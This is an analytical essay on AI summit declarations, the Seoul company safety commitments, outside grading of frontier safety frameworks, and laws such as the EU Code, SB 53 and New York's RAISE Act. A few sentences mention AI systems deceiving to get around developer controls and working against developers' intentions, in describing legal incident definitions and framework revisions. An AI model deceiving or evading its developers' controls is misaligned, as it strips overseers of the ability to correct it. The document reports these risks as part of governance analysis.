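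Reported totals of signatories to the New Delhi Declaration differ partly because Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit ended (The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026)).

India delayed publication of the summit statement by a day to collect more signatories. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian technology minister, said on the Friday that more than 70 had signed and that he hoped to pass 80, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). India doesn't seem to have weakened the text to win the last few. The version that EU members received eight days before publication, in the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), differs from the final one only in small corrections, so any concessions must have been made before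 then.

There was little left to concede. The words "risk", "safety" and "governance" don't appear. "Voluntary" appears ten times, and the signers "take note of" various charters, platforms and playbooks six times. One sentence even resembles a passage from Bletchley:

| Declaration | What needs deeper understanding | How much it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "these potential risks and … actions to address them" | "especially urgent" |
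| New Delhi, 2026 | "the potential security aspects" | "remains important" |

In New Delhi, the United States signed a text that, like the one it had refused to sign in Paris, is largely about spreading the benefits of AI. But the New Delhi text doesn't use the words "inclusive", "sustainable" or "diversity" or mention the UN, and it promises to respect "national sovereignty". At the summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, suggests that the US may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules or new international bodies.

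Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with what it said a year earlier. If it refused the Paris statement because the text was too unclear on governance and national security, it had more reason to refuse the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't mention governance and says only a little about security, in general terms. Britain's choices in both years match those of the United States. It may also have come to expect less from the summits, but that would not explain why it was so strict in Paris.

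China was nearly absent from the summit, which coincided with the Chinese New Year (Perrigo, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, 2026). It still endorsed the declaration, which suggests that signing required little.

### Do vaguer texts win more states?

The table compares the four texts with the widest membership, scored by the same method as before. The Seoul ministers' statement gets 2 points each for actor and date and 1 each for action and threshold. Paris and New Delhi each get 2 for actor and 1 for action, though a strict scorer might not count taking note of a charter as an action.

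| Text | Specificity (out of 12) | Countries | Of the 28 Bletchley countries | Uses of "risk" | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 4 | 28 | 28 | 18 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers | 6 | 27 | 25 | 22 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris | 3 | 57 | 22 | 1 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi | 3 | 87 | 26 | 0 | Signed | Signed |

The two least specific texts have the most signers, which fits the claim that vaguer texts win more states, but the summits' guest lists also differed greatly. CSIS notes that Britain limited its summit to 100 people from 30 countries, while France welcomed more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Bletchley could not have matched the 57 signers in Paris, whatever its wording. All 28 countries on the Bletchley list endorsed its text, whereas at most 57% of the countries represented in Paris endorsed the text there, though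 some of those countries may have had only researchers or companies present.

Following the same 28 countries from summit to summit removes most of this problem. All 28 signed at Bletchley by definition, so the useful comparison is between the three later texts. The Seoul ministers' text was twice as specific as the Paris statement, and three more of the original countries signed it. Only one more signed at New Delhi than at Seoul. These differences are small, given so few countries and a change of government in Washington, but they don't suggest that vague wording is enough to keep a group together.

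The additional signers also have little power over frontier AI. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Perrigo that companies develop frontier AI almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. An agreement between those two governments would therefore cover more of it than an agreement among the other 85 countries on the New Delhi list.

### Do states refuse because of detail?

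China's absence from the Seoul ministers' text is the only refusal in this series that the level of detail might explain, and the reason for it is uncertain. The reported American objections in Paris were to topics and political language, while Britain and Italy asked for more detail. This evidence suggests that a text's framing can deter a government from signing as easily as a precise commitment can. The word "inclusive" places no burden on any government, but an administration opposed to diversity policies associated it with a political programme it rejected.

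However, most objections to detail don't show up in the lists of signers. A government that dislikes a precise clause will usually ask the drafters to change it. If they agree, it signs, and the only trace of its objection is a vaguer text. The Seoul plan for thresholds may have disappeared this way, although the French organisers' own lack of interest would also explain it. Objections to detail tend to remove clauses during drafting, and they reduce the number of signers only when the host refuses to change the text.

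Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes from Paris that combining extreme risks with economic growth, diversity and present harms in one process would produce weak texts and more conflict between people with different priorities. He recommends separate talks on the security risks of the most advanced models, which he expects the United States to find less threatening because they wouldn't require broad regulation. This seems right for texts that require something of their signers. Nearly everyone signed the New Delhi declaration, which had seven themes, but they accepted no firm duty on any of them.

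### Empty words or a first step

Critics at almost every summit have complained that the declarations commit governments to little. Fortune (2023) found few firm commitments in the Bletchley Declaration, though it thought this unsurprising for the first text of its kind and a compromise between rivals. After New Delhi, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute dismissed the result as "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). She took the wide support, especially from the United States, as a sign that the AI industry approved of the agenda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab objected in *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) that there was no way to hold governments to their principles.

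Defenders of Bletchley reply that the agreement itself was new. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called it a "landmark agreement", and the government's announcement, reprinted in ADS's *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration* (2023), stressed that the signers included both the United States and China. The argument is good, even though the host had an obvious interest in praising its own summit. Each of those two governments could now know that its main rival had publicly accepted that AI might cause catastrophic harm and escape control. Even a short, vague text can create this kind of common knowledge, which makes later talks about controls easier to start.

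The defence is much weaker for the later texts. China did not sign the detailed warnings at Seoul, and the United States did not sign in Paris. Both signed in New Delhi but acknowledged no severe risk there. Of the texts compared here, Bletchley is the only one in which both governments recognised the danger of catastrophe. A later government can also lose interest in what an earlier one recognised, as happened in the United States after 2024.

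Some regret that the Paris statement dropped severe risk, but Tasioulas and his colleagues welcomed its move from existential threats to human rights, sustainability and the future of work. They thought the main failure was that democratic governments could not agree on how to regulate AI.

Stuart Russell, who has signed several of the stricter texts, called the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential" and thought the most important thing was that there were any at all. He wanted countries to build on them with binding legal commitments. Kratsios had ruled out global governance of AI the day before.

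## The Seoul company commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own risk thresholds in less than nine months, while ministers only hoped to develop proposals for shared ones. The companies' pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, falls between the detailed texts and the vague ones. It sets out who must publish what and by when, but lets each company decide what level of risk is unacceptable.

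### What the companies promised

In AGORA's copy, the pledge has eight numbered paragraphs and a preamble. Three promises matter most:

- Each company would publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.
- The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless the company reduces them.
- If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model at all.

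Anyone can check the first promise online. The third is the strictest and makes no exception for what competitors do, but its effect depends entirely on the threshold a company sets under the second. A company could set that threshold so high that it would never have to stop a model.

The commitments put some limits on how companies choose their thresholds. Companies should explain how they set them and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and outsiders should be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the thresholds can refer to a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, so two companies can both comply while measuring different things.

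The signers can also limit their obligations in two ways. Their approaches "may evolve", as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. The pledge also covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind could argue that it has no frontier model and doesn't need to write a framework.

### One page for firms from six countries

The first sixteen signers came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Rishi Sunak called it a world first for so many leading AI companies from different parts of the globe to make the same commitments.

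Letting companies set their own thresholds probably made this easier. Under the text, they should take advice from their "home governments" where appropriate and respect international agreements that those governments have joined. Zhipu could therefore consult the Chinese government and Mistral the French, and neither had to accept another government's view of intolerable risk. With a common threshold, the companies would first have had to agree on what risk was intolerable, a question the ministers had just postponed.

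The pledge required little that was new from some signers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the pledge drew on them.

According to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, the pledge's creators approached Chinese firms before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge announced by CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank. The two pledges share some language, including promises to attack their own models to find weaknesses and to be open about what the models can do. The Chinese pledge lacks the Seoul text's focus on red lines and what to do when a model reaches them. Singer suggests that the Chinese government, which wanted AI to boost the economy, may have seen red lines as too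 restrictive.

Even thresholds that companies could set themselves may therefore have been too demanding for most Chinese developers. Politics complicates the comparison, though, because a Chinese firm has more reason to accept an invitation from its own ministry's think tank than from the British and South Korean governments. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, did join the Seoul pledge on 7 February 2025, along with the American firms Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). The deadline was three days later.

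### Who published a framework

The fullest record of compliance comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models and first proposed such frameworks in 2023. The table combines METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with its March 2025 report (METR, 2025).

| Company | Home | Joined | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | May 2024 | Had one since September 2023 |
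| OpenAI | United States | May 2024 | Had one since 2023 |
| Google | United States | May 2024 | Had one before the summit, from Google DeepMind |
| Amazon | United States | May 2024 | Published by March 2025 |
| Meta | United States | May 2024 | Published by March 2025 |
| Microsoft | United States | May 2024 | Published by March 2025 |
| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | Published by March 2025 |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | Published by March 2025 |
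| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | Published by March 2025 |
| xAI | United States | May 2024 | Draft by March 2025, final version in August 2025 |
| Magic | United States | February 2025 | Published by March 2025 |
| Nvidia | United States | February 2025 | Published by March 2025 |
| IBM | United States | May 2024 | Substitute: a summary of its existing AI governance |
| Samsung | South Korea | May 2024 | Substitute: a framework for AI that runs on its devices |
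| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | None |
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | None |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | None |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | China | May 2024 | None |
| 01.ai | China | February 2025 | None |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | None |

Twelve of the twenty signers have published a framework, two have offered something else and six have published nothing. Of those six, Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework on 3 June 2026, the evidence cutoff for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). METR's undated list is the best evidence on the other four.

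Nine of the eleven American signers published a framework, but only three of the nine from elsewhere did. None of the Chinese companies published one, and neither did Mistral, the only signer from the European Union. Most of the companies that gave the list its geographical breadth therefore didn't keep the commitment. Signers with more power over frontier AI had a much better record, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published something.

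The deadline seems to have prompted several companies to publish. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them that year. The twelve frameworks METR counted were all public by March. If the two counts cover the same companies, at least seven frameworks appeared within about ten weeks, around a summit whose date the signers had agreed on in advance. Some of these companies might have written a policy anyway, but without the deadline, so many would probably not have finished at about the same time.

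Which companies met the deadline is less certain. Nine days after it passed, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signers and gave six an F. The same number of original signers have no framework or only a substitute, so the other ten had probably all published something by then. xAI's framework was still a draft, and the company finished it on 20 August, according to dates listed by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

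Published totals conflict because people count different things. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of twenty signers broke the promise, which matches METR's list if substitutes don't count. The Midas Project checked every component of the pledge and found that ten of sixteen fell short, including Meta and xAI as well as the companies that had published nothing.

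METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) allows a stricter count, because it records what each of the twelve frameworks contained in December 2025. Nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three, while Cohere had none. A framework without a capability threshold doesn't necessarily breach the pledge, which allows other kinds of threshold. But if the pledge is read as a promise to set limits on dangerous capabilities and to stop if those limits can't be kept, six of the twenty signers had put that in writing.

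### The same clause, filled in two ways

METR prints the companies' wording side by side, which shows how much room the threshold clause left. In their 2025 versions, OpenAI and Meta both set thresholds for biological weapons:

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks |
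| Threshold | "High": the model gives meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat | "Critical": the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe |
| Compared with what | The tools available in 2021 | Anything else that would enable the same scenario |
| Response | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Stop development if the company can't reduce the risk |

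If OpenAI and Meta each trained a model that could guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, and a rival had already released a free model that could do the same, the two companies could classify their models differently. OpenAI's model would cross its threshold despite the rival's release, because OpenAI compares its model with what people could do in 2021. Meta could argue that its model does not "uniquely" enable anything, because the graduate could use the rival's. Meta's model would then be below its critical threshold, but might still meet one of its two lower thresholds, which depend on how much a model helps.

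Meta's comparison therefore sets a looser rule for the second company to release a dangerous model than for the first. If every developer used it, each release would make the next easier to justify. OpenAI's fixed baseline avoids this, but its wording is also imprecise, since "meaningful" help could mean a little or a lot.

OpenAI and Meta both kept the promise to set thresholds, but their thresholds also differ in what they cover. A model that could automate AI research would fall under one of OpenAI's thresholds but, in July 2025, under none of Meta's.

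### How outsiders graded the frameworks

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, and phrases like "may consider" score lower than firm promises. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

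The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked a panel of seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. The table shows SaferAI's overall scores and the FLI panel's grades for frameworks alone.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
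| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | |
| Amazon | 18% | |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | |
| Magic | 11% | |
| Naver | 10% | |
| Cohere | 8% | |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational because nuclear and aviation safety had decades to develop, so a score of 34% is less damning than it would be in an exam. A more useful figure is 54%, which a hypothetical company would score if it adopted the best existing provision on every criterion. The median company scored 18%, so most companies could do far better just by adopting their competitors' provisions.

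The gaps are in the areas where the Seoul text left companies the most freedom. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but none reached 25% for defining how much risk they would accept before stopping. They mostly used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and they published the reasoning behind all 780 scores so that others can check it. They scored documents, not behaviour, and cite the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without the test results it had promised in its framework.

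FLI gave Z.ai a D- even though it had not published a framework, largely because the panel gave it credit for Chinese regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that FLI has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That is a reason to judge Mistral's models differently, but it doesn't explain why the company didn't publish the document it had promised. The promise is also more important for open models in one respect, because a developer can't recall them after discovering a danger.

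The assessors disagree about some companies. SaferAI ranked Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while FLI ranked it below. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their narrower focus on what a framework commits a company to. SaferAI, FLI and the Midas Project all ranked Anthropic first, and none gave any company a high mark.

### Later changes to the thresholds

Grades from 2025 can go out of date quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later.

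xAI made one of the clearest changes. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework that came out the next month no longer had them, as Stelling and colleagues found. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because its model had crossed them. But a company that had kept its draft would have had to explain why Grok 4 was acceptable.

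The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) nevertheless credited xAI with quantitative thresholds. Both descriptions can be right, since a company can set a numerical threshold for how often its model misbehaves in tests without limiting what the model is able to do. The institute criticized xAI for not specifying what would happen after a breach. It praised Meta for basing thresholds on real-world outcomes but thought the trigger for action was too high.

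The promise to stop has weakened most. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all softened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced several binding promises, including one on pausing, with industry-wide recommendations that it did not commit to following alone. A year earlier, Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

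It is reasonable for a company to promise to stop only if its competitors do too. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the danger may be nearly as great, and that company has lost its influence. But if two companies each promise to stop only if the other does, both can pass their own risk thresholds, continue training and truthfully claim to have kept their word.

The Seoul signers promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds, and the text makes no exception for what rivals do. A company that makes this promise depend on its rivals has arguably left the pledge, even if it still publishes a framework. Its best defence is the sentence allowing approaches to evolve, but that sentence also obliges companies to give their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their frameworks without clearly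 justifying the changes or keeping a record of them.

Other revisions made frameworks stricter or broader. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, AI systems that work against their developers' intentions, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release to its framework. Meta's 2025 framework covered only weapons and cyberattacks, but in 2026 the company added provisions on loss of control. It also promised to assess the catastrophic risks of using its models internally and, "as appropriate", send summaries to the authorities. Companies have therefore tended to cover more dangers while promising less about how they will respond to them.

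### From company policy to law

The companies' frameworks did not stay entirely voluntary. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they meet these duties by signing a code of practice. The code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

The EU Code leaves companies to write their own thresholds, but with less freedom than the Seoul commitments. According to METR's comparison, companies must define measurable levels of risk, so the word "severe" is not enough, and at least one level must be beyond what the model has already reached. The Code also asks for a "state-of-the-art" framework. In an example framework for developers, METR (2025) quotes the definition of this term as going beyond best practice, so the standard for every company should rise if the leading ones improve.

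The list of companies that signed the EU Code differs from the list that published frameworks under the Seoul commitments. Mistral signed the Code, so it must give the AI Office a framework, though it has never published one. Meta published a framework but declined to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, and Z.ai took no public position on it.

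California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is closer to the Seoul text. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. As in the Seoul commitments, the company chooses the thresholds, but SB 53 adds a fine of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

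This rule could discourage specific promises. A company that writes "we will stop training if the model can do X" can break the law by continuing to train, but it can hardly break the law if it only writes "we may consider stopping". In December 2025 Anthropic responded to the new rules by publishing a separate compliance framework while keeping its older voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues judged the framework less comprehensive than the policy. The EU Code requires measurable levels, however, so a developer active in both places can't be vague everywhere.

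New York's RAISE Act also regulates large developers, and it defines a "critical safety incident" in the same way as California. The definition includes a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls outside a test, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The main difference is speed:

| | Ordinary deadline for reporting | If someone's life is in imminent danger |
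|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours |

The Seoul signers had promised only to "work toward information sharing" and to share details with governments where appropriate. As late as 2026, OpenAI told FLI that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body. On incidents, the laws therefore went well beyond what companies were already doing.

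It is harder to establish how much the Seoul pledge contributed to any of this. When the companies signed, Dan Hendrycks, who also advised xAI, predicted that the pledge would "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". The British technology minister, Michelle Donelan, thought it was too early to legislate, according to *Big AI companies sign safety pledge* (2024). Hendrycks was right about the direction, since the EU Code and the laws in California and New York all came after the pledge.

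The order of events fits his prediction but doesn't prove it, because lawmakers could have borrowed the idea from Anthropic's or OpenAI's 2023 frameworks without any summit. METR's side-by-side quotations show that the laws and the company policies resemble each other, but not who copied whom. People could also have carried ideas from the frameworks to the laws. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, wrote in *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) that SaferAI had co-written G42's framework and published its own model for managing AI risk, which he thought the EU Code had since largely improved on. This links framework-writing with the EU Code but involves Seoul only indirectly, as the reason G42 needed a framework.

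The pledge's most plausible contribution was to get more companies to publish a framework. Three companies had one before the summit, and twelve had one by the following March. A law requiring every large developer to publish a framework is easier to pass when most of them have already published one, because they can't easily claim that it is impossible.

### Visible failure and cheap success

Supporters of the pledge can point out that people know who broke it. The Midas Project could grade the signers nine days after the deadline because they had signed publicly and promised a document by a set date. Nobody can make a similar list of governments that failed to carry out the Bletchley Declaration. The grades also suggest that the duty wasn't trivial, since eight of the twenty signers didn't properly fulfil it.

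But a company can miss a target because it is hard or because missing it has no consequences. IBM and Samsung surely had the resources to write a few pages about severe risks. Mistral remained a signatory without a framework, and in 2026 its chief executive was still dismissing warnings of extreme risk as "distraction tactics". The signature of a company that doubts the danger and publishes nothing adds little to the commitments.

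The critics base their case on the twelve successes. A company could fulfil the dated promise with almost any document that called itself a safety framework, and SaferAI's scores suggest that several came close to doing so. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, anticipated this. It called the pledge the best possible short of everyone committing to a specific policy, but raised the concern that almost nobody read such policies or checked whether companies followed them, and that people would simply say that some companies had safety plans and others didn't.

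It takes a minute to find out that Mistral has no framework. SaferAI's researchers needed over 100,000 words of notes to explain how good the other twelve companies' frameworks were, and few ministers or journalists will read them. The pledge therefore put much more public pressure on companies that published no framework than on those that published weak ones.

Specific wording in a company's framework can help outsiders judge whether it has kept its commitments. Google DeepMind promised in its framework to run new tests whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google upgraded a mode of Gemini 3 called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a demanding reasoning test, against 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older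 Gemini 3 Pro model, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Most readers would probably call the difference in scores a material increase. The framework's wording was the only thing they could hold Google to, and no independent body could rule on what it meant.

The critics are right about the thresholds and the supporters are right about the deadline, so a judgment of the commitments depends on what other agreement was possible. A text with one common threshold would have been much more valuable if the same companies had signed it. But most Chinese firms refused even the flexible version, and the ministers couldn't agree on thresholds either, so a common threshold would probably have meant fewer signers or no agreement at all. An easier improvement would have been for the companies to promise to use measurable thresholds and to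 name someone outside the company to check them. The signers had already accepted in principle that outsiders should be able to tell when a model crosses a line, so this would have asked little more of them.

The six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 had all published frameworks under the Seoul pledge. The accord has four points and emphasizes independent audits and "robust internal controls", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It adds the outside check that the Seoul text lacked, but its signers all come from one country.

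## Whether vague agreements lead to action or replace it

When six AI companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" and expected it to lead to something firmer. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the matter as settled (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

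An agreement is *enabling* if it raised the chance of a later, more concrete step, and *blocking* if it lowered that chance. Many agreements are probably neither. Both terms depend on what would have happened without the agreement, which nobody can observe.

Suppose signing a declaration raises the chance that a government sets up an AI testing agency from 60% to 70%. If the government signs and then sets up the agency, the odds are six to one that it would have done so anyway, assuming the declaration never discourages a government that was going to act. A declaration can therefore enable action even if most of the results people credit to it would have happened without it.

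Three kinds of evidence help to narrow this down:

| Evidence | Suggests enabling | Suggests blocking | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The step comes soon afterwards, especially by a date the agreement set | Work that was moving ahead stalls after the signing | The agreement and the step may both be responses to the same event |
| Citation | The people who took the step name the agreement as a reason | Opponents of the step argue that the agreement is enough | Politicians cite whatever suits them |
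| Earlier plans | Nobody had proposed the step before | A stronger proposal was close to adoption before the signing | Some plans are secret, and many announced plans fail |

It is harder to show that a vague agreement blocked new rules, because rules that were never drafted leave no record. The most useful evidence is usually a statement in which an opponent of new rules cites the agreement as a reason not to have them.

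### The case for starting broad

Environmental diplomats often begin with a *framework convention*, a general treaty that sets an aim and a schedule of meetings. They negotiate specific duties later, in treaties called *protocols*.

The convention creates a forum, so diplomats know when they will next have to report progress to one another. It usually has a small staff to prepare the next text. Scientists write assessments that all the governments accept, so negotiators don't have to start every meeting by arguing about the facts. A minister who wants strict rules can also present them to sceptical colleagues as fulfilling an existing promise.

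The most successful example is the Vienna Convention of March 1985, in which governments promised to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted to restrict the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosol cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Neither side gave way, so the delegates passed a resolution asking the UN's environment programme to continue the negotiations and aim for a protocol in 1987.

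In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on schedule, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Its preamble cites their obligation under the Vienna Convention to take appropriate measures. In 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out completely. In timing and citation, this is about as strong as the evidence gets that a vague agreement can lead to action.

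The third kind of evidence is less favourable to the view that the Vienna Convention led to the Montreal Protocol. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and UN negotiations had been going on since 1982. Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. The convention took legal effect only in September 1988, a year after governments had signed the protocol, so its own meetings and staff can't explain how quickly the protocol was agreed. The delegates' most useful decision in Vienna was probably to keep negotiating towards a deadline.

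Vienna is also a weaker example of starting broad than it seems. Fewer than thirty governments signed the vague original convention, though they were powerful and included those of the main CFC producers. Most of the world joined after the specific rules existed, encouraged by restrictions on trade with non-members and, from 1990, a fund to help developing countries comply.

### The climate convention

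By the tests above, the UN climate convention was enabling too. More than 150 countries signed it at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, agreeing to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate without deciding how much warming would be dangerous. At their first annual conference, in Berlin in 1995, they set a deadline for a protocol, and they adopted one on time at Kyoto in 1997.

But the Kyoto Protocol, which the 1992 climate convention enabled, achieved much less. It took effect only in 2005, without the United States, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1992.

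A compromise in the original 1992 text also made the next step harder. Governments had attached a list of industrialised countries to the convention, and in Berlin they agreed that only those countries would take on new duties. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries. China, which was not on the list, had no target under Kyoto even after it became the largest emitter. Governments largely gave up the division between listed and unlisted countries in the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each country set its own target, much as each company set its own thresholds after Seoul.

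Two cases can't show how much a treaty's design matters, because the problems were so different. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas whole economies ran on fossil fuels. As with CFCs, a handful of companies build frontier AI, but the money at stake is closer to that in fossil fuels, and the developers have no substitute to sell.

### The case for starting small

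In 1996, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom left open whether states must choose between deep cooperation and wide membership. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they argued that a small group of committed states that admits others later can reach deeper cooperation than a group that includes everyone from the beginning.

A hypothetical case, based on the eleven ranked states described earlier, shows how the order could matter. Each state now emits eleven tonnes of a pollutant. The greenest state wants a common limit of one tonne, the next wants two, and so on up to eleven. Limits are whole numbers. Each state votes for whichever limit is closer to the one it wants, and any change needs a two-thirds majority.

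If all eleven states start together, eight of them must agree. They can adopt a limit of six tonnes, because the eight greenest states all prefer six to eleven. They can't adopt five, because the eighth greenest state finds five and eleven equally far from what it wants. They also can't tighten the limit later, because only five states would vote for that.

Now suppose the five greenest states start alone and set a limit of three tonnes, which their middle member prefers. When the other six join, eight of the eleven states vote to raise the limit to four. Only seven would vote to raise it again to five, which is too few, so it stays at four. Both cases end with the same eleven members and use the same voting rule, but the group that started small ends with a limit of four tonnes instead of six.

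The example leaves out why the last six states would join. The most reluctant one must go from eleven tonnes to four, so it needs something in return, such as money or market access. The European Economic Community, which began with six countries in 1957, was able to require later entrants to accept its existing laws because access to its market was so valuable.

Starting with a small group of committed states also fails if those states have little power over the outcome. A country without a frontier AI company gives up almost nothing by banning dangerous models, and its ban will hardly affect companies in California or Hangzhou. For AI, a small founding group would probably have to include the United States and China, neither of which is among the most enthusiastic states.

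### How a vague agreement can get in the way

Signing a declaration can give a government an excuse not to act. A minister who is asked why there is no law on frontier AI can mention the summit, and may not be asked again for a year. A critic who offers this explanation would need to find ministers who used the declaration that way, preferably ones who had earlier been under pressure to legislate.

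Weeks spent negotiating a communiqué also leave less time for other AI policy work, because the same few officials often handle summits, bilateral talks and domestic rules. This loss is easy to exaggerate, since officials freed from a summit might have been assigned to something unrelated to AI.

Weak commitments can become the norm. Drafters like to reuse language that governments have already accepted, which can make anything stricter seem extreme. The division of countries in the climate convention worked somewhat like this.

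All three explanations hold only if governments could have agreed on something better. If they were never going to agree on binding rules, a vague declaration did not replace such rules.

### What came out of Bletchley

The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, but neither needed the declaration to do so. Sunak announced the British institute, which grew out of an existing taskforce, a week before the summit. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on 1 November, the same day governments published the declaration.

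The summit may have affected the timing, since hosts and visitors both want something to present. That effect would come from holding the summit rather than from the declaration's wording, and a meeting with no joint text might have had it too.

| Result | Before the summit | Afterwards | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Taskforce since spring 2023; institute announced on 26 October | Tested models from leading companies | Became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
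| American institute | Executive order on 30 October | Tested models jointly with the British | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
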